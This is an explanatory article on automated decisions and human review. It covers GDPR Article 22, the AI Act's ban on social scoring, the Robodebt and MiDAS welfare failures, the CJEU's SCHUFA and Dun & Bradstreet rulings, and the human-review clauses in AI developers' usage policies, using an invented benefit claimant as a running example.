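# Human review of automated decisions and the limits on social scoring by public authorities

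## Automated decisions, human review and social scores

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes or largely determines. Welfare agencies, banks, employers and police forces use such software to decide, or help decide, who gets a benefit, a loan, a job interview or a visit from an investigator. Many laws, and some AI companies' terms of use, require a person to take part in these decisions. Some laws also forbid social scoring, even if a person reviews the scores. Social scoring means rating people over time by their behaviour or traits and then treating them worse in unrelated settings or out of proportion to what they did.

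Both rules rest on distinctions that are easy to state but hard to apply, especially the distinction between decisions made in effect by software and those made by a person. A single benefit claim, handled in different ways, illustrates most of these distinctions.

### One claim, decided three ways

Nadia, an invented claimant, rents a flat, works irregular shifts in a warehouse and applies to her city's welfare agency for help with the rent. The agency's software combines her form with what the agency already holds about her and produces a risk score, a number or label that estimates how likely a person is to do something, in this case commit fraud. Nadia has told the truth, but she scores 65 out of 100, and the agency treats scores of 60 and above as suspicious.

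Suppose first that the software acts on the score alone, refusing the claim and sending a letter without any official opening the file. This is a solely automated decision, meaning that no person plays a meaningful part in it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts such decisions. The decision is still solely automated when a clerk types Nadia's paper form into the system. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, older guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, a process may still be solely automated when a person enters the data.

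It is harder to say whether a decision is solely automated when a clerk signs the refusals without reading them. The legal scholar Lee Bygrave (2000) addressed this problem in *Minding the machine*, when he analysed the wording of an earlier EU law. He observed that a very strict reading of "solely" would cover few decisions or none, since people write the programs. He preferred to ask whether anyone actively assesses the software's result before it becomes a formal decision. By that standard, a refusal that an official signs without reading is still solely automated.

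The agency can instead have the software produce only a score. An official, Daniel, sees "65, high risk" beside Nadia's name, calls the warehouse, learns that her pay varies because her shifts do, and approves the claim. Software that gives a score or recommendation to a person who then decides is decision support, and departing from the recommendation, as Daniel does, is an override. Daniel is also a human in the loop, because he must act before each decision takes effect. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) compare this role to a gate, because the system cannot produce a decision without the person's contribution. They count a compulsory signature as a gate too, however routine it has become.

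The phrase "human in the loop" means that a person has a place in the process, but it doesn't specify what they do there. An official who has thirty seconds for each file and a manager who disapproves of overrides is as much in the loop as Daniel with his telephone. Meaningful human involvement requires someone with the authority, information, competence and time to change the outcome. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) summarises similar guidelines from European data protection authorities, under which the reviewer needs the authority and competence to alter the decision and should weigh information beyond the software's output.

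In the third version the software decides again, but an official watches the stream of results and can step in. Baum and Laux call this person a human on the loop, and a switch rather than a gate, because the process runs to its end unless the person interrupts it. If the official is off sick, Nadia's refusal still goes out, whereas a system that required approval would leave claims to pile up undecided. The difference can look like a matter of degree because one influential scale of automation puts a computer that acts once a human approves just one level below a computer that gives the human a limited time to veto.

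Timing also matters, because only an official who can act before a decision takes effect can change that decision. An official who checks refusals before the letters go out can still reverse Nadia's. Reading a weekly log allows an official to correct the settings for later claimants, but it comes too late for Nadia, who already has her letter. People can also set limits in advance, for example by letting the software approve claims but never refuse them, and adjust those limits as results come in. Baum and Laux treat all of these as corrective roles.

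Human oversight is the wider arrangement by which people monitor a system and can correct, override or stop it. It can include the official at the dashboard, a supervisor who samples Daniel's decisions, and a manager who can switch the model off. Under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, high-risk systems must be designed so that people can oversee them (European Commission, *Article 14*). High-risk systems are AI systems in uses that the Act allows only under set conditions. According to Baum and Laux, oversight in the legal sense requires people who are prepared and able to intervene effectively, so a place on the organisation chart is not enough.

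A single agency can use several of these arrangements at once. Software might select, without human involvement, the fifty files that investigators open on Monday, while Daniel decides what happens to the payment in each case. Whether a person "takes part" therefore depends on which decision is meant. The selection also matters, because an investigation can burden an honest claimant whatever Daniel decides at the end.

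### From data to score to flag

Nadia's score comes from profiling, the automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Bygrave divides profiling into making a profile and applying it. To make a profile, a developer might gather several thousand old claims that investigators have marked as fraudulent or honest, and run a program to find the features that best separate the two groups. The result is a model, a formula that takes the facts of a new claim and returns a number.

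In a very simple model, every claimant starts with 10 points. Two changes of address within a year add 20, earnings that vary by more than a third from month to month add 25, and a late form adds 10. All of these apply to Nadia, so her score is 65. Models in actual use can combine far more features, sometimes in ways their users cannot follow, but they also turn facts about a person into a number by a fixed procedure.

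Nadia's score measures how closely she resembles people whom investigators caught in the past, not anything she did wrong. It also carries forward any imbalance in whom they chose to investigate. Levitina makes the general point that systems that learn from historical data may contain its biases, and that vulnerable groups can suffer most from them.

The agency must also choose a threshold, the score at which the software flags a claim. Suppose 10,000 people claim in a year and 200 of them are cheating. With the threshold at 60, the software flags 150 of the cheats. It also flags 490 honest people, because 5% of the 9,800 honest claimants score that high. Those 490 people, including Nadia, are false positives, meaning they were wrongly flagged. The 50 cheats it misses are false negatives.

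If the agency raises the threshold to 80, the software flags perhaps only 1% of honest claimants, or 98 people, but it now catches 80 cheats and misses 120. As long as the scores of honest and dishonest claimants overlap, no threshold eliminates both kinds of error. Whenever the agency sets the threshold, it makes a policy choice about how many honest people to trouble for each fraud caught, whether or not anyone there discusses it in those terms.

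The figures are invented, but the same pattern holds wherever the thing sought is rare. At the lower threshold, the software wrongly flags only one honest claimant in twenty, but 490 of its 640 flags, more than three in four, fall on honest people because they are so much more numerous. A score of 65 cannot be read as a 65% chance of fraud unless someone has checked the scale against real outcomes.

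An official who reviews those 640 flags would have to reject most of them to get the cases right. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes that less likely. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions use personal data, describes officials who defer to software because it seems to have expertise they lack. The EDPS considers a process equivalent in effect to an automated one when a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. If Daniel deferred in this way, his review would not help Nadia.

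Some systems show officials a category instead of a number, but the category is also derived from data and carries the same risk of error. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm that sorted jobseekers into three groups by data such as age, education and work history. The group determined how much support a person received.

The EDPS counts systems that follow predefined rules as automated decision-making, as well as those built with AI. One of its examples is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019. Robodebt compared the income that welfare recipients had reported with the tax office's data, and a mismatch often led to a debt notice without adequate human oversight. A fixed rule of this kind can be easier to inspect than a learned model, but it can still produce false accusations, and officials can still approve its results without properly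 checking them.

### Decisions that matter, and scores that spread

Laws on automated decisions cover consequential decisions, which are those that affect a person's legal rights, income, work, housing, credit, education, health care or liberty. Nadia's refusal qualifies because it takes away money she needs for rent. Bygrave, writing about the earlier EU law, excluded trivial effects. He noted that the European Commission apparently thought that sending a sales brochure to people selected by a computer did not affect them significantly. He also argued that a decision can be significant even when it leaves a person's situation unchanged, as when an automated test leads an employer to reject every applicant. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the newer law, gives examples of high-risk uses that include scoring exams, sorting job applicants' CVs and credit scoring that can prevent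 someone from getting a loan.

Nadia's fraud score is used only to check benefit claims. According to *Recital 31* of the AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a social score draws on behaviour in many settings, or on personal traits, and leads to worse treatment in unrelated settings or to treatment harsher than the conduct warrants. If the city added library fines and neighbours' complaints to Nadia's score and then used the total to move her child down the nursery waiting list, that use would have little to do with checking her claim.

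### From the French law of 1978 to the AI Act

The European rules began in France, after a scandal over SAFARI, a government plan to link the state's records on each citizen through a single identifier. The final text, in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), became law in 1978. It barred courts from basing any judgement of human behaviour on an automated profile, and barred public bodies and private firms from basing one on such a profile alone. It also gave people a right to know and contest the information and reasoning used against them. The legislators had noticed "crime coefficients" in the United States and, according to Djeffal's *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (2020), feared that officials would use the computer to avoid responsibility, though they conceded that human decisions are fallible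 too. A 1995 EU directive extended a softer version to every member state, giving people a right not to be subject to certain solely automated decisions, with exceptions. While drafting it, the European Commission warned that a human decision-maker might give too much weight to a result with an "apparently objective and incontrovertible character", a tendency now called automation bias. The GDPR replaced the directive in 2018 and kept the right in Article 22. The AI Act of 2024 added duties for those who build and use AI systems, and banned some practices outright. Its ban on social scoring has applied since February 2025, but an amendment in mid-2026 delayed the high-risk rules, and those for uses such as hiring and access to public services now start on 2 December 2027, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

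### What people disagree about

The oldest position, the French one, is that a person must decide. On this view, someone who can hear Nadia's side and answer for the result should judge her case, and software may at most inform that judgement. Others would let machines decide, as long as a person can review the decision if she objects. They argue that most claims are routine and that officials' time is better spent on the disputed ones. The AI Act's approach is to design the system so that whoever is on duty can understand what it does and stop it.

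Critics of human review think it gives false comfort. They argue that if officials rarely catch the software's mistakes, a rule that gives them the final say protects the agency more than the person affected, and may help keep a bad system in use. Supporters of bans think some scoring is wrong however well it works and however carefully a person checks it, and so should be forbidden.

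## The case for requiring a human decision

Reviewers cost money and slow an agency down, so people who want the law to require a human decision have to explain what the human contributes. Some of their reasons concern what an agency owes a claimant like Nadia, whatever the result. They also predict that human involvement prevents mistakes, and two benefit schemes that went badly wrong, in Australia and Michigan, give some evidence on whether it does.

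### What a person adds

Daniel approved Nadia's claim because he telephoned the warehouse and learned something the form had no box for. Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008), a study of automation in American public agencies, explained why software cannot easily do the same. Citron distinguished rules from standards. A rule, such as a speed limit, fixes in advance which facts count. A standard, such as a duty to drive reasonably, leaves the decision-maker to weigh whatever turns out to matter. Software always applies rules, because a programmer has settled the result for each set of facts before any claimant appears. Citron therefore argued that agencies should not automate standards, or any policy that lets people plead extenuating circumstances that software cannot anticipate. Where a law says an official "may" do something, she took the word as a sign that a person should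 decide.

Her position is narrower than a general right to a human decision. She preferred automation where consistency matters more than discretion, and where human prejudice is a bigger danger than deference to the machine. In a later article with Ryan Calo, *The Automated Administrative State*, she argued that agencies should adopt new tools only when they strengthen the grounds of the agency's legitimacy. Under Citron's argument, Daniel would have little to do if Nadia's rent support depended only on her income and household size, but someone would have to hear her explanation if the law excused a late form for a good reason.

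The French legislators of 1978 worried that officials would hide behind the computer, and Citron gave new reasons for that worry. She argued that programmers change rules when they turn them into code, although no legislature has given them the power to make policy, and that neither the public nor the courts can easily see the changes. She described a man whom a federal database wrongly matched to a child-support debt of US$206,000. He and his lawyer needed more than two months to persuade a district attorney's office in California that the match was wrong. If a named official must make the decision, that official has to defend the result to people like him. Citron also wanted officials who hear appeals to explain in detail how much they had relied on the computer's findings, because people who must give reasons tend to check more carefully.

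Both of these arguments would weaken if software became good enough at handling unusual facts and explaining itself. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) looked for a reason that would hold even then. They expect the claim that humans catch errors which machines miss to "wear thin as technology evolves". They argue instead from democratic equality, which they take to mean that people who decide about others should, in principle, be liable to the same kind of decision themselves. A juror who may one day be a defendant judges with the thought "there but for the grace of God go I". Because a machine never stands trial, they would accept robot judges only once there are robot defendants.

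They developed this idea for criminal juries, and it is somewhat weaker in a welfare office. Unlike the software, Daniel could lose his job and apply for help with his own rent, but a civil servant with a permanent post may not feel that risk strongly. A critic can also ask why changing places matters. If it matters because it keeps those in power careful and restrained, other safeguards might do the same for a machine judge.

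### One fault in every file

An official who misreads a rule gets only her own files wrong, and comparing them with her colleagues' files may reveal the mistake. If a programmer misreads the rule, the system repeats the error in every file, so there is no correct file for comparison. Citron documented this in Colorado, where programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system between 2004 and 2007. One rule denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer by applying income and asset limits that no law authorised. The state took two years to correct it. Over the whole period, the system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions.

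Colorado's experience suggests that putting a person at the end of the process does not solve the problem. Eligibility workers there reviewed and finalised the computer's decisions. They found some faults and entered fictitious data to get round them, but the rules stayed in the code. Citron concluded that officials trust computers so readily that a system with human sign-off differs little in practice from one without it.

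Australia's Robodebt scheme went further and removed most of the human checking. Its central fault was that the software estimated a person's fortnightly earnings by dividing the tax office's annual figure by 26, even though the welfare agency reduced each fortnight's benefits according to what the person earned in that fortnight.

A person might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lose her job, and claim benefits for the second half, correctly reporting that she is earning nothing.

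| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned each fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| What averaging showed | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |

The software averaged her earnings over the year and treated her as having concealed A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights she was on benefits. Under a simplified income test that ignores the first A$150 a fortnight and then removes 60 cents of benefit for each further dollar, the imaginary A$1,000 cuts her entitlement by A$510. Over 13 fortnights, that creates a debt of A$6,630, although she owes nothing. Every figure that went into the calculation was correct. Averaging works for people who earn the same amount all year, but people who move in and out of benefits are the least likely to do that.

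Before the Robodebt scheme, compliance officers examined about 20,000 discrepancies a year and could ask employers for the fortnightly figures. By late 2016 the department was sending about 20,000 notices a week and leaving recipients to disprove the debts, sometimes with payslips several years old. When the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, raised against some 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this from 381,000 of them. It agreed to repay that money, cancel the remaining debts and pay A$112 million in compensation, including legal costs. In July 2023 the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and found that removing the human element at the outset was a key factor in the harm. Lawyers reopened the class action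 with evidence that the commission had brought out, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

A caseworker who looked at the woman's file would probably have seen that her job ended in December. That is good evidence for human review, but the Commission's account also shows people failing at other points. Government lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation, but the proposal that went to Cabinet left this out. From 2017, members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled in individual cases that an average did not prove a debt. They had power only over those cases, and the department kept averaging everyone else's income without appealing the rulings.

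Michigan comes closer to offering a comparison, because its unemployment agency issued some fraud findings with staff involvement and some without. The agency launched MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. The software looked for mismatches between what claimants and employers had reported, sometimes by spreading a quarter's wages evenly over its weeks, much as Robodebt did with a year's. It sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used, and could find fraud if they didn't answer. The penalty was up to four times the disputed benefit, on top of repayment.

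The agency later reviewed the 62,784 fraud findings it had made up to August 2015. Software alone had produced 40,195 of them, and the agency judged 85% of those wrong. Of the 22,589 findings with some human involvement, it judged 44% wrong. Many accounts give 93% for the software, a figure from the agency's first, partial review, which judged 20,965 of 22,427 automatic findings wrong. The 85% figure is better because it covers all the automatic findings.

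The large gap between 85% and 44% doesn't measure what a reviewer contributes, because nobody assigned the cases at random. A claimant who never answered the questionnaire could go straight to an automatic finding, while staff may have handled files with more information in them. "Some human involvement" could mean anything from a telephone call to a keystroke. A finding counted as wrong if it did not hold up as fraud, so some of these claimants may still have been overpaid by honest mistake. The 44% figure is striking even without the comparison, since it represents about 9,900 wrongful accusations of fraud sent out after a person had taken part.

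### Huq's objections

Results like these led the legal scholar Aziz Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), to doubt that such a right is the remedy. He was considering Article 22 of the GDPR and a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that a risk score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. Huq pointed out that people design every algorithm, so every decision involves people. A right to a human decision must therefore mean a right to have a person step in after the software has classified someone, and he found no general justification for that.

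He first answered the common complaint that machines are opaque by arguing that people are too. We cannot see into other people's minds, and officials cannot always explain how they reached a conclusion. Experts can at least test software by changing one input at a time and watching the result. He also did not accept that a human hearing is more dignified. At a hearing, a welfare claimant may meet a hurried stranger who airs her failings and dislikes her, and some people would rather deal with a machine that does not judge them.

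Huq's main argument was that the evidence shows well-designed software usually makes fewer mistakes than people on tasks both can do, and that people who override it tend to add more mistakes than they remove. He cited studies in which probation officers made a risk tool less accurate by adjusting its results. He also cited federal sentencing in the United States, where the Supreme Court in 2005 freed judges from binding guidelines, which he treated as a simple algorithm. Differences between judges then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies also found wider racial gaps.

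The strength of this argument depends on how accurate the software is. Nadia's agency flags 640 people, of whom 490 are honest and 150 are cheating. Suppose a reviewer clears 60% of the honest people and, by mistake, 30% of the cheats. She corrects 294 errors and makes 45 new ones, so review reduces the total by 249. Now suppose a better model flags the same 150 cheats but only 40 honest people. The same reviewer corrects 24 errors and still makes 45, so review increases the total by 21. A government that considers wrongly refusing an honest person worse than missing a fraud might still want the review, but it could no longer justify it by the total number of errors.

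Huq applied a similar test to the case that troubled him most, that of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whom the data scientist Cathy O'Neil had written about. Taylor lost federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the mistake came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it. Huq argued that a right to human review, though it seems well suited to her case, would also be used by people without a good one, and that wealth or education may predict an appeal better than innocence does. Reviewers would have no easy way to tell honest claimants like Catherine from scheming ones, whom he named Elizabeth Taylors, and each schemer who succeeds may take a benefit from someone who needs it. He added that where the law makes only a few facts relevant, new facts from the claimant cannot change the decision anyway.

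Huq tentatively proposed a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human one. At a minimum, the software should not rest on flawed training data and should meet ordinary industry standards, and courts should be able to enforce these requirements. Scarce money would go to auditing the system as a whole. He considered software unsuitable where there is too little data, where the question is one of cause, or where the decision has an ethical component, and he acknowledged that many of the tools governments were using were badly flawed. Cary Coglianese took up the proposal in *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) and suggested that the public's preference for human decisions may eventually give way to demands for decisions by AI.

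Others reject the inference that machines should decide because humans decide badly. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that it overlooks how complex both kinds of decision-making are, and that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, give the example of mercy. They argue that someone who could be in the other person's place can show it, that a humane legal system depends on it, and that nobody could automate it even in principle. Huq had already answered that officials grant mercy at their discretion, so the hope of receiving it cannot be the basis of a right. That answer works against a plea for leniency, but it is weaker where the law itself tells officials to consider hardship, because the claimant is then entitled to have someone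 consider it.

Robodebt supports both sides. An audit of the kind Huq favours, comparing a few hundred averaged incomes with the payslips behind them, would have exposed the fault within weeks. But one person's case ended the practice. Deanna Amato challenged her debt with the help of Victoria Legal Aid, and in November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that averaged income was not a lawful basis for the debt. Huq accepts that individual reviews can help detect faults in a system. His alternative also needs people who can enforce it, and a claimant can show that a letter contradicts her payslips much more easily than that a model is badly calibrated. The Australian government offered its welfare recipients neither remedy, though the two are compatible.

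### The same rule in AI companies' terms

Shany (2023) studied how new human rights have won acceptance and lists the usual justifications as including moral claims, an analysis of the problem and broad political support. Companies that sell AI models now also support requiring a human decision. The three largest American developers write this requirement into the terms their customers accept, so it can bind an employer or a welfare agency in a country with no such law.

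OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires a qualified person to "meaningfully review" certain recommendations, "with the authority to change or modify" them, before anyone relies or acts on them. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* forbids customers to automate, "without human supervision", decisions that significantly harm people's rights in fields Google considers high-risk.

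| Company | Areas covered |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Critical infrastructure, education, housing, employment, finance and credit, insurance, legal, medical, essential government services, product safety components, national security and law enforcement, migration |
| Anthropic | Legal advice, medical advice, personal finance, credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and credentials, access to healthcare, public benefits and services, legal status and adjudication |
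| Google | Employment, healthcare, finance, legal, housing, insurance, social welfare (given as examples) |

Google's wording seems to allow a human on the loop, who might well count as supervising decisions. Anthropic's does not, because it requires the reviewer to act first. That reviewer must also have the training or experience to evaluate the output, and remains responsible for the result. OpenAI does not define "human review".

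The version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* that applied in November 2025 covered only high-stakes "decisions". The current version adds "actions", which include transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect someone's rights, safety or access to essential services. The change suits AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating other software. If an agent files a form that ends Nadia's tenancy, it has seriously affected her even if nobody at the agency would call the filing a decision. OpenAI had already moved in this direction in *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025), where it told users not to automate stock trades or make automated decisions in sensitive domains without human involvement.

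Anthropic has also widened its rule, which its *Usage Policy Update* had limited to outputs that reach consumers, excluding dealings between businesses. The current version, which ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* dates to 12 November 2026, applies to anyone who uses the company's models to make a high-risk recommendation, and it requires that the person affected be told that AI played a part. Some wholly favourable decisions, such as granting a public benefit, need no review. Nadia's approval could therefore go out automatically where the law allowed it, but a refusal or a reduced payment would need Daniel's review. Another exemption covers a fixed formula that the model applies without judging the individual. Robodebt's averaging was a fixed formula, so a similar scheme might fall outside the rule. Anthropic forbids customers to use its models to make or suggest decisions in law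 enforcement and criminal justice, even with a reviewer.

Google's history is less clear. An older text of its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* prohibited automated decisions in these fields, in a clause that did not mention human supervision. Google rewrote the policy on 17 December 2024, according to Swipe Insight's *Google Updates Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy with Clearer Guidelines* (2024), and on paper, at least, the rewrite replaced the ban with a requirement for supervision. Google described the rewrite in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* as a simplification that changed neither the rules nor their enforcement.

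The companies enforce these terms mainly by watching for misuse and restricting access. Anthropic's staff monitor use and may warn a customer, slow or limit the service, or end it. OpenAI can also withdraw access, and it lets users appeal. Google uses both automated systems and human review, according to its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page. In a statement that Amnesty International published in June 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it combines its restrictions on commercial users with safeguards in the models.

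Such methods are better at finding forbidden content than at finding a missing reviewer. A developer may be able to see a request to rank 300 job applicants, but not what the customer does with the ranking afterwards. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic explains in its policy how it would learn whether anyone had read the list, and neither gives an example of a customer who lost access for leaving the reviewer out. Anthropic may also adapt its restrictions for some government customers, and OpenAI may approve particular uses that it otherwise prohibits. However, OpenAI has ruled out supporting high-stakes national security decisions, including those on the use of force, without "appropriate human judgment and accountability". Nadia is not a party to any of these contracts. If her agency broke one, the developer could cut off the agency's access, but neither company's policy gives her a way to have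 her claim reopened.

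## European data protection law on decisions made solely by machine

Article 22 of the GDPR binds the agency itself, so a claimant in the EU does not have to rely on a developer's terms of use. The article gives Nadia "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way. The same rule applies to companies.

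Article 22 applies only when a decision rests solely on automated processing and either has legal effects on a person or "similarly significantly" affects them. The GDPR does not define "decision", but its preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. Refusing a benefit that a statute grants has a legal effect. A bank's refusal of a loan usually leaves the customer's legal rights unchanged, since nobody is entitled to a loan, but it can do just as much harm and falls under "similarly significantly".

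### When a score is already a decision

Many organisations produce scores but leave the decisions to others. SCHUFA, a private German company, estimates how likely consumers are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court papers call OQ after it received negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that the lenders made the decisions.

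The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to order anything more. OQ appealed, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision. The case was the Court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023).

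The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision where a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. On the score's effects, the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low.

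The Court was also worried about a gap in legal protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its method to OQ. The bank might have to, but it generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. By treating the score as a decision, the Court placed the duty to explain on SCHUFA, which had the information.

As a result, SCHUFA may produce such scores only if one of the exceptions in Article 22 covers them. German law has a provision on credit scoring, but the Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about it because it regulates the use of scores, not their creation. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains that the CJEU left the German court to establish whether the score had determined the refusal, whether an exception applied, and whether SCHUFA met the conditions attached to it.

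The same reasoning should apply to a city that buys fraud scores from a contractor or receives them from a national agency. The Court did not say how strongly the recipient must rely on a score for it to count as a decision. If officials refuse 98% of the claimants whom a contractor marks as high risk, the contractor's score looks like a decision. If they refuse 60%, a lawyer could argue either side. OQ had been refused a loan, so it is also unclear how the ruling applies to a score that only selects people for investigation.

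### A ban, or a right that someone must invoke

Lawyers disagreed for years about whether Article 22 is a right that people must invoke or a ban. Its wording gives each person a "right", which could mean that an agency may automate its decisions until somebody objects. If it is a ban, the agency has to obey it from the start.

To invoke a right against automated refusals, someone like Nadia would first have to know that her refusal was automated, which she may not learn from the city's letter. Under a ban, the refusal is unlawful even if she never finds out, and a regulator can act on behalf of thousands of claimants who did not complain.

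The article's structure also supports reading it as a ban. People whose cases fall under an exception can already ask for a human to intervene after the decision. If everyone else had to ask too, the main rule would give them little more than the exceptions do. Levitina reads the article as a general prohibition drafted as a right, under which a person must review the case before the final decision. In the SCHUFA case, the CJEU called it "a prohibition in principle", which an organisation can breach even if nobody has invoked it. The ruling largely settled the dispute over the present text, but the European Commission has proposed a rewrite. *Beyond Simplification*, a paper from the digital rights network EDRi, describes the proposal as turning the ban into a permission with conditions.

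### The exceptions, and the one that public authorities use

Article 22 allows a solely automated decision in three situations: when it is necessary for entering into or carrying out a contract with the person, when a law authorises it, or when the person has given explicit consent. An online lender might rely on the contract or on consent.

An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least allow the person to obtain human intervention, give her point of view, and contest the decision. These rights are normally used after the automated decision, and somebody has to ask for them. Where no exception applies, a human has to be involved before the decision takes effect.

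A stricter rule protects sensitive data, which include data on health, religion, political opinions, trade union membership, sexual orientation and ethnic origin. A solely automated decision may use these data only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and both cases require suitable safeguards. Nationality is not on the list, though it may reveal a person's ethnic origin. An agency that used Nadia's medical certificates in its fraud model would need to satisfy this rule as well as one of the ordinary exceptions.

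Public authorities mostly have to rely on an authorising law. Nadia has no contract with the welfare office, and her consent would rarely be valid, because someone who needs help with the rent is hardly free to refuse. The GDPR's preamble warns against relying on consent where a public authority has this kind of power over someone. It also mentions monitoring for fraud and tax evasion as something a law may authorise.

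The CJEU held in SCHUFA that a law authorising solely automated decisions must itself contain suitable safeguards, including the person's rights to obtain human intervention, express their views and challenge the decision. The law must also require appropriate statistical methods, measures to correct inaccurate data and reduce errors, and protection against discrimination. The GDPR's general principles still apply, so the data must be accurate, relevant and limited to what the purpose requires.

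Germany has added its own limit in Section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017. The section covers administrative acts, which are binding rulings by an authority in individual cases. An authority may issue one entirely by automatic means only if another law allows it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Discretion is a choice about what to do, as when an office "may" waive a debt. A margin of assessment is freedom to judge whether a vague condition is met, such as whether a candidate is suitable for a post.

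This comes close to Citron's distinction between rules and standards. Housing benefit falls instead under a parallel provision, section 31a of Book X of the social code. That section allows full automation as long as there is no reason for an official to handle the case, and the authority must take account of relevant facts from the claimant that the automatic procedure would miss. Nadia's explanation of her irregular shifts is a fact of that kind.

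Limiting automation to cases without discretion would not have prevented every disaster described so far, because Robodebt's averaging was arithmetic and involved no discretion. The German rule would still have helped, since the department would have needed a legal provision allowing the machine to issue the debts, and someone drafting it might have noticed that averaging was unlawful.

### What explanation a person is owed

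The right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who cannot find out how the software reached it. Article 15 of the GDPR therefore entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Companies and claimants disagreed about how much this covers, and the question reached the CJEU in a dispute over a €10-a-month mobile phone contract.

An Austrian operator refused a contract to a customer known as CK because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit information company, rated her a poor risk. The data protection authority ordered the company to explain the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet went to court, arguing that anything beyond what it had already told her was a protected trade secret. It lost in 2019 and the judgment became final, but it gave her no further information. The City of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling because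 it thought the company had done enough to comply.

According to the judgment, available on the free legal database BAILII, the company told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it supplied showed that her credit standing was very good, yet her actual profile had led the operator to treat her as unable to afford €10 a month. An expert appointed by the Vienna administrative court thought she should get the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to get a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and the six months after hers, so that she could check the answer.

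The Vienna court asked the CJEU how far the duty went. In February 2025 the Court recognised a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must let the person understand which of their data the company used and how. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed account of every step meets this standard, and a company cannot refuse to explain a system because it is complex. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain how it had arrived at CK's actual profile, because that profile differed from the result it had reported to her.

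*Automated credit assessment* (2025), a CJEU press release, notes that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far a change in her data would have changed the result. Nadia, for example, scored 65 against a threshold of 60, and 10 of those points came from handing in her form late. The agency could tell her that with a punctual form she would have scored 55, and the software would not have flagged her. She would also have stayed below 60 with steady earnings or without the two changes of address. Knowing this, she could correct a mistaken entry or argue that a late form is poor evidence of fraud.

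An explanation of this sort covers only one person's result. Nadia would not learn from it that 490 of the agency's 640 flags are on honest claimants, which may be the best argument against relying on the score at all. To learn that, she would need figures on the whole system, and the Court was not asked whether she could have them.

The Court held that a company cannot refuse access just by declaring information a trade secret. If Dun & Bradstreet believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it must give the material to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much CK may see. Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would endanger a business secret. EU law does not allow this, because a country may not fix the result of that weighing in advance.

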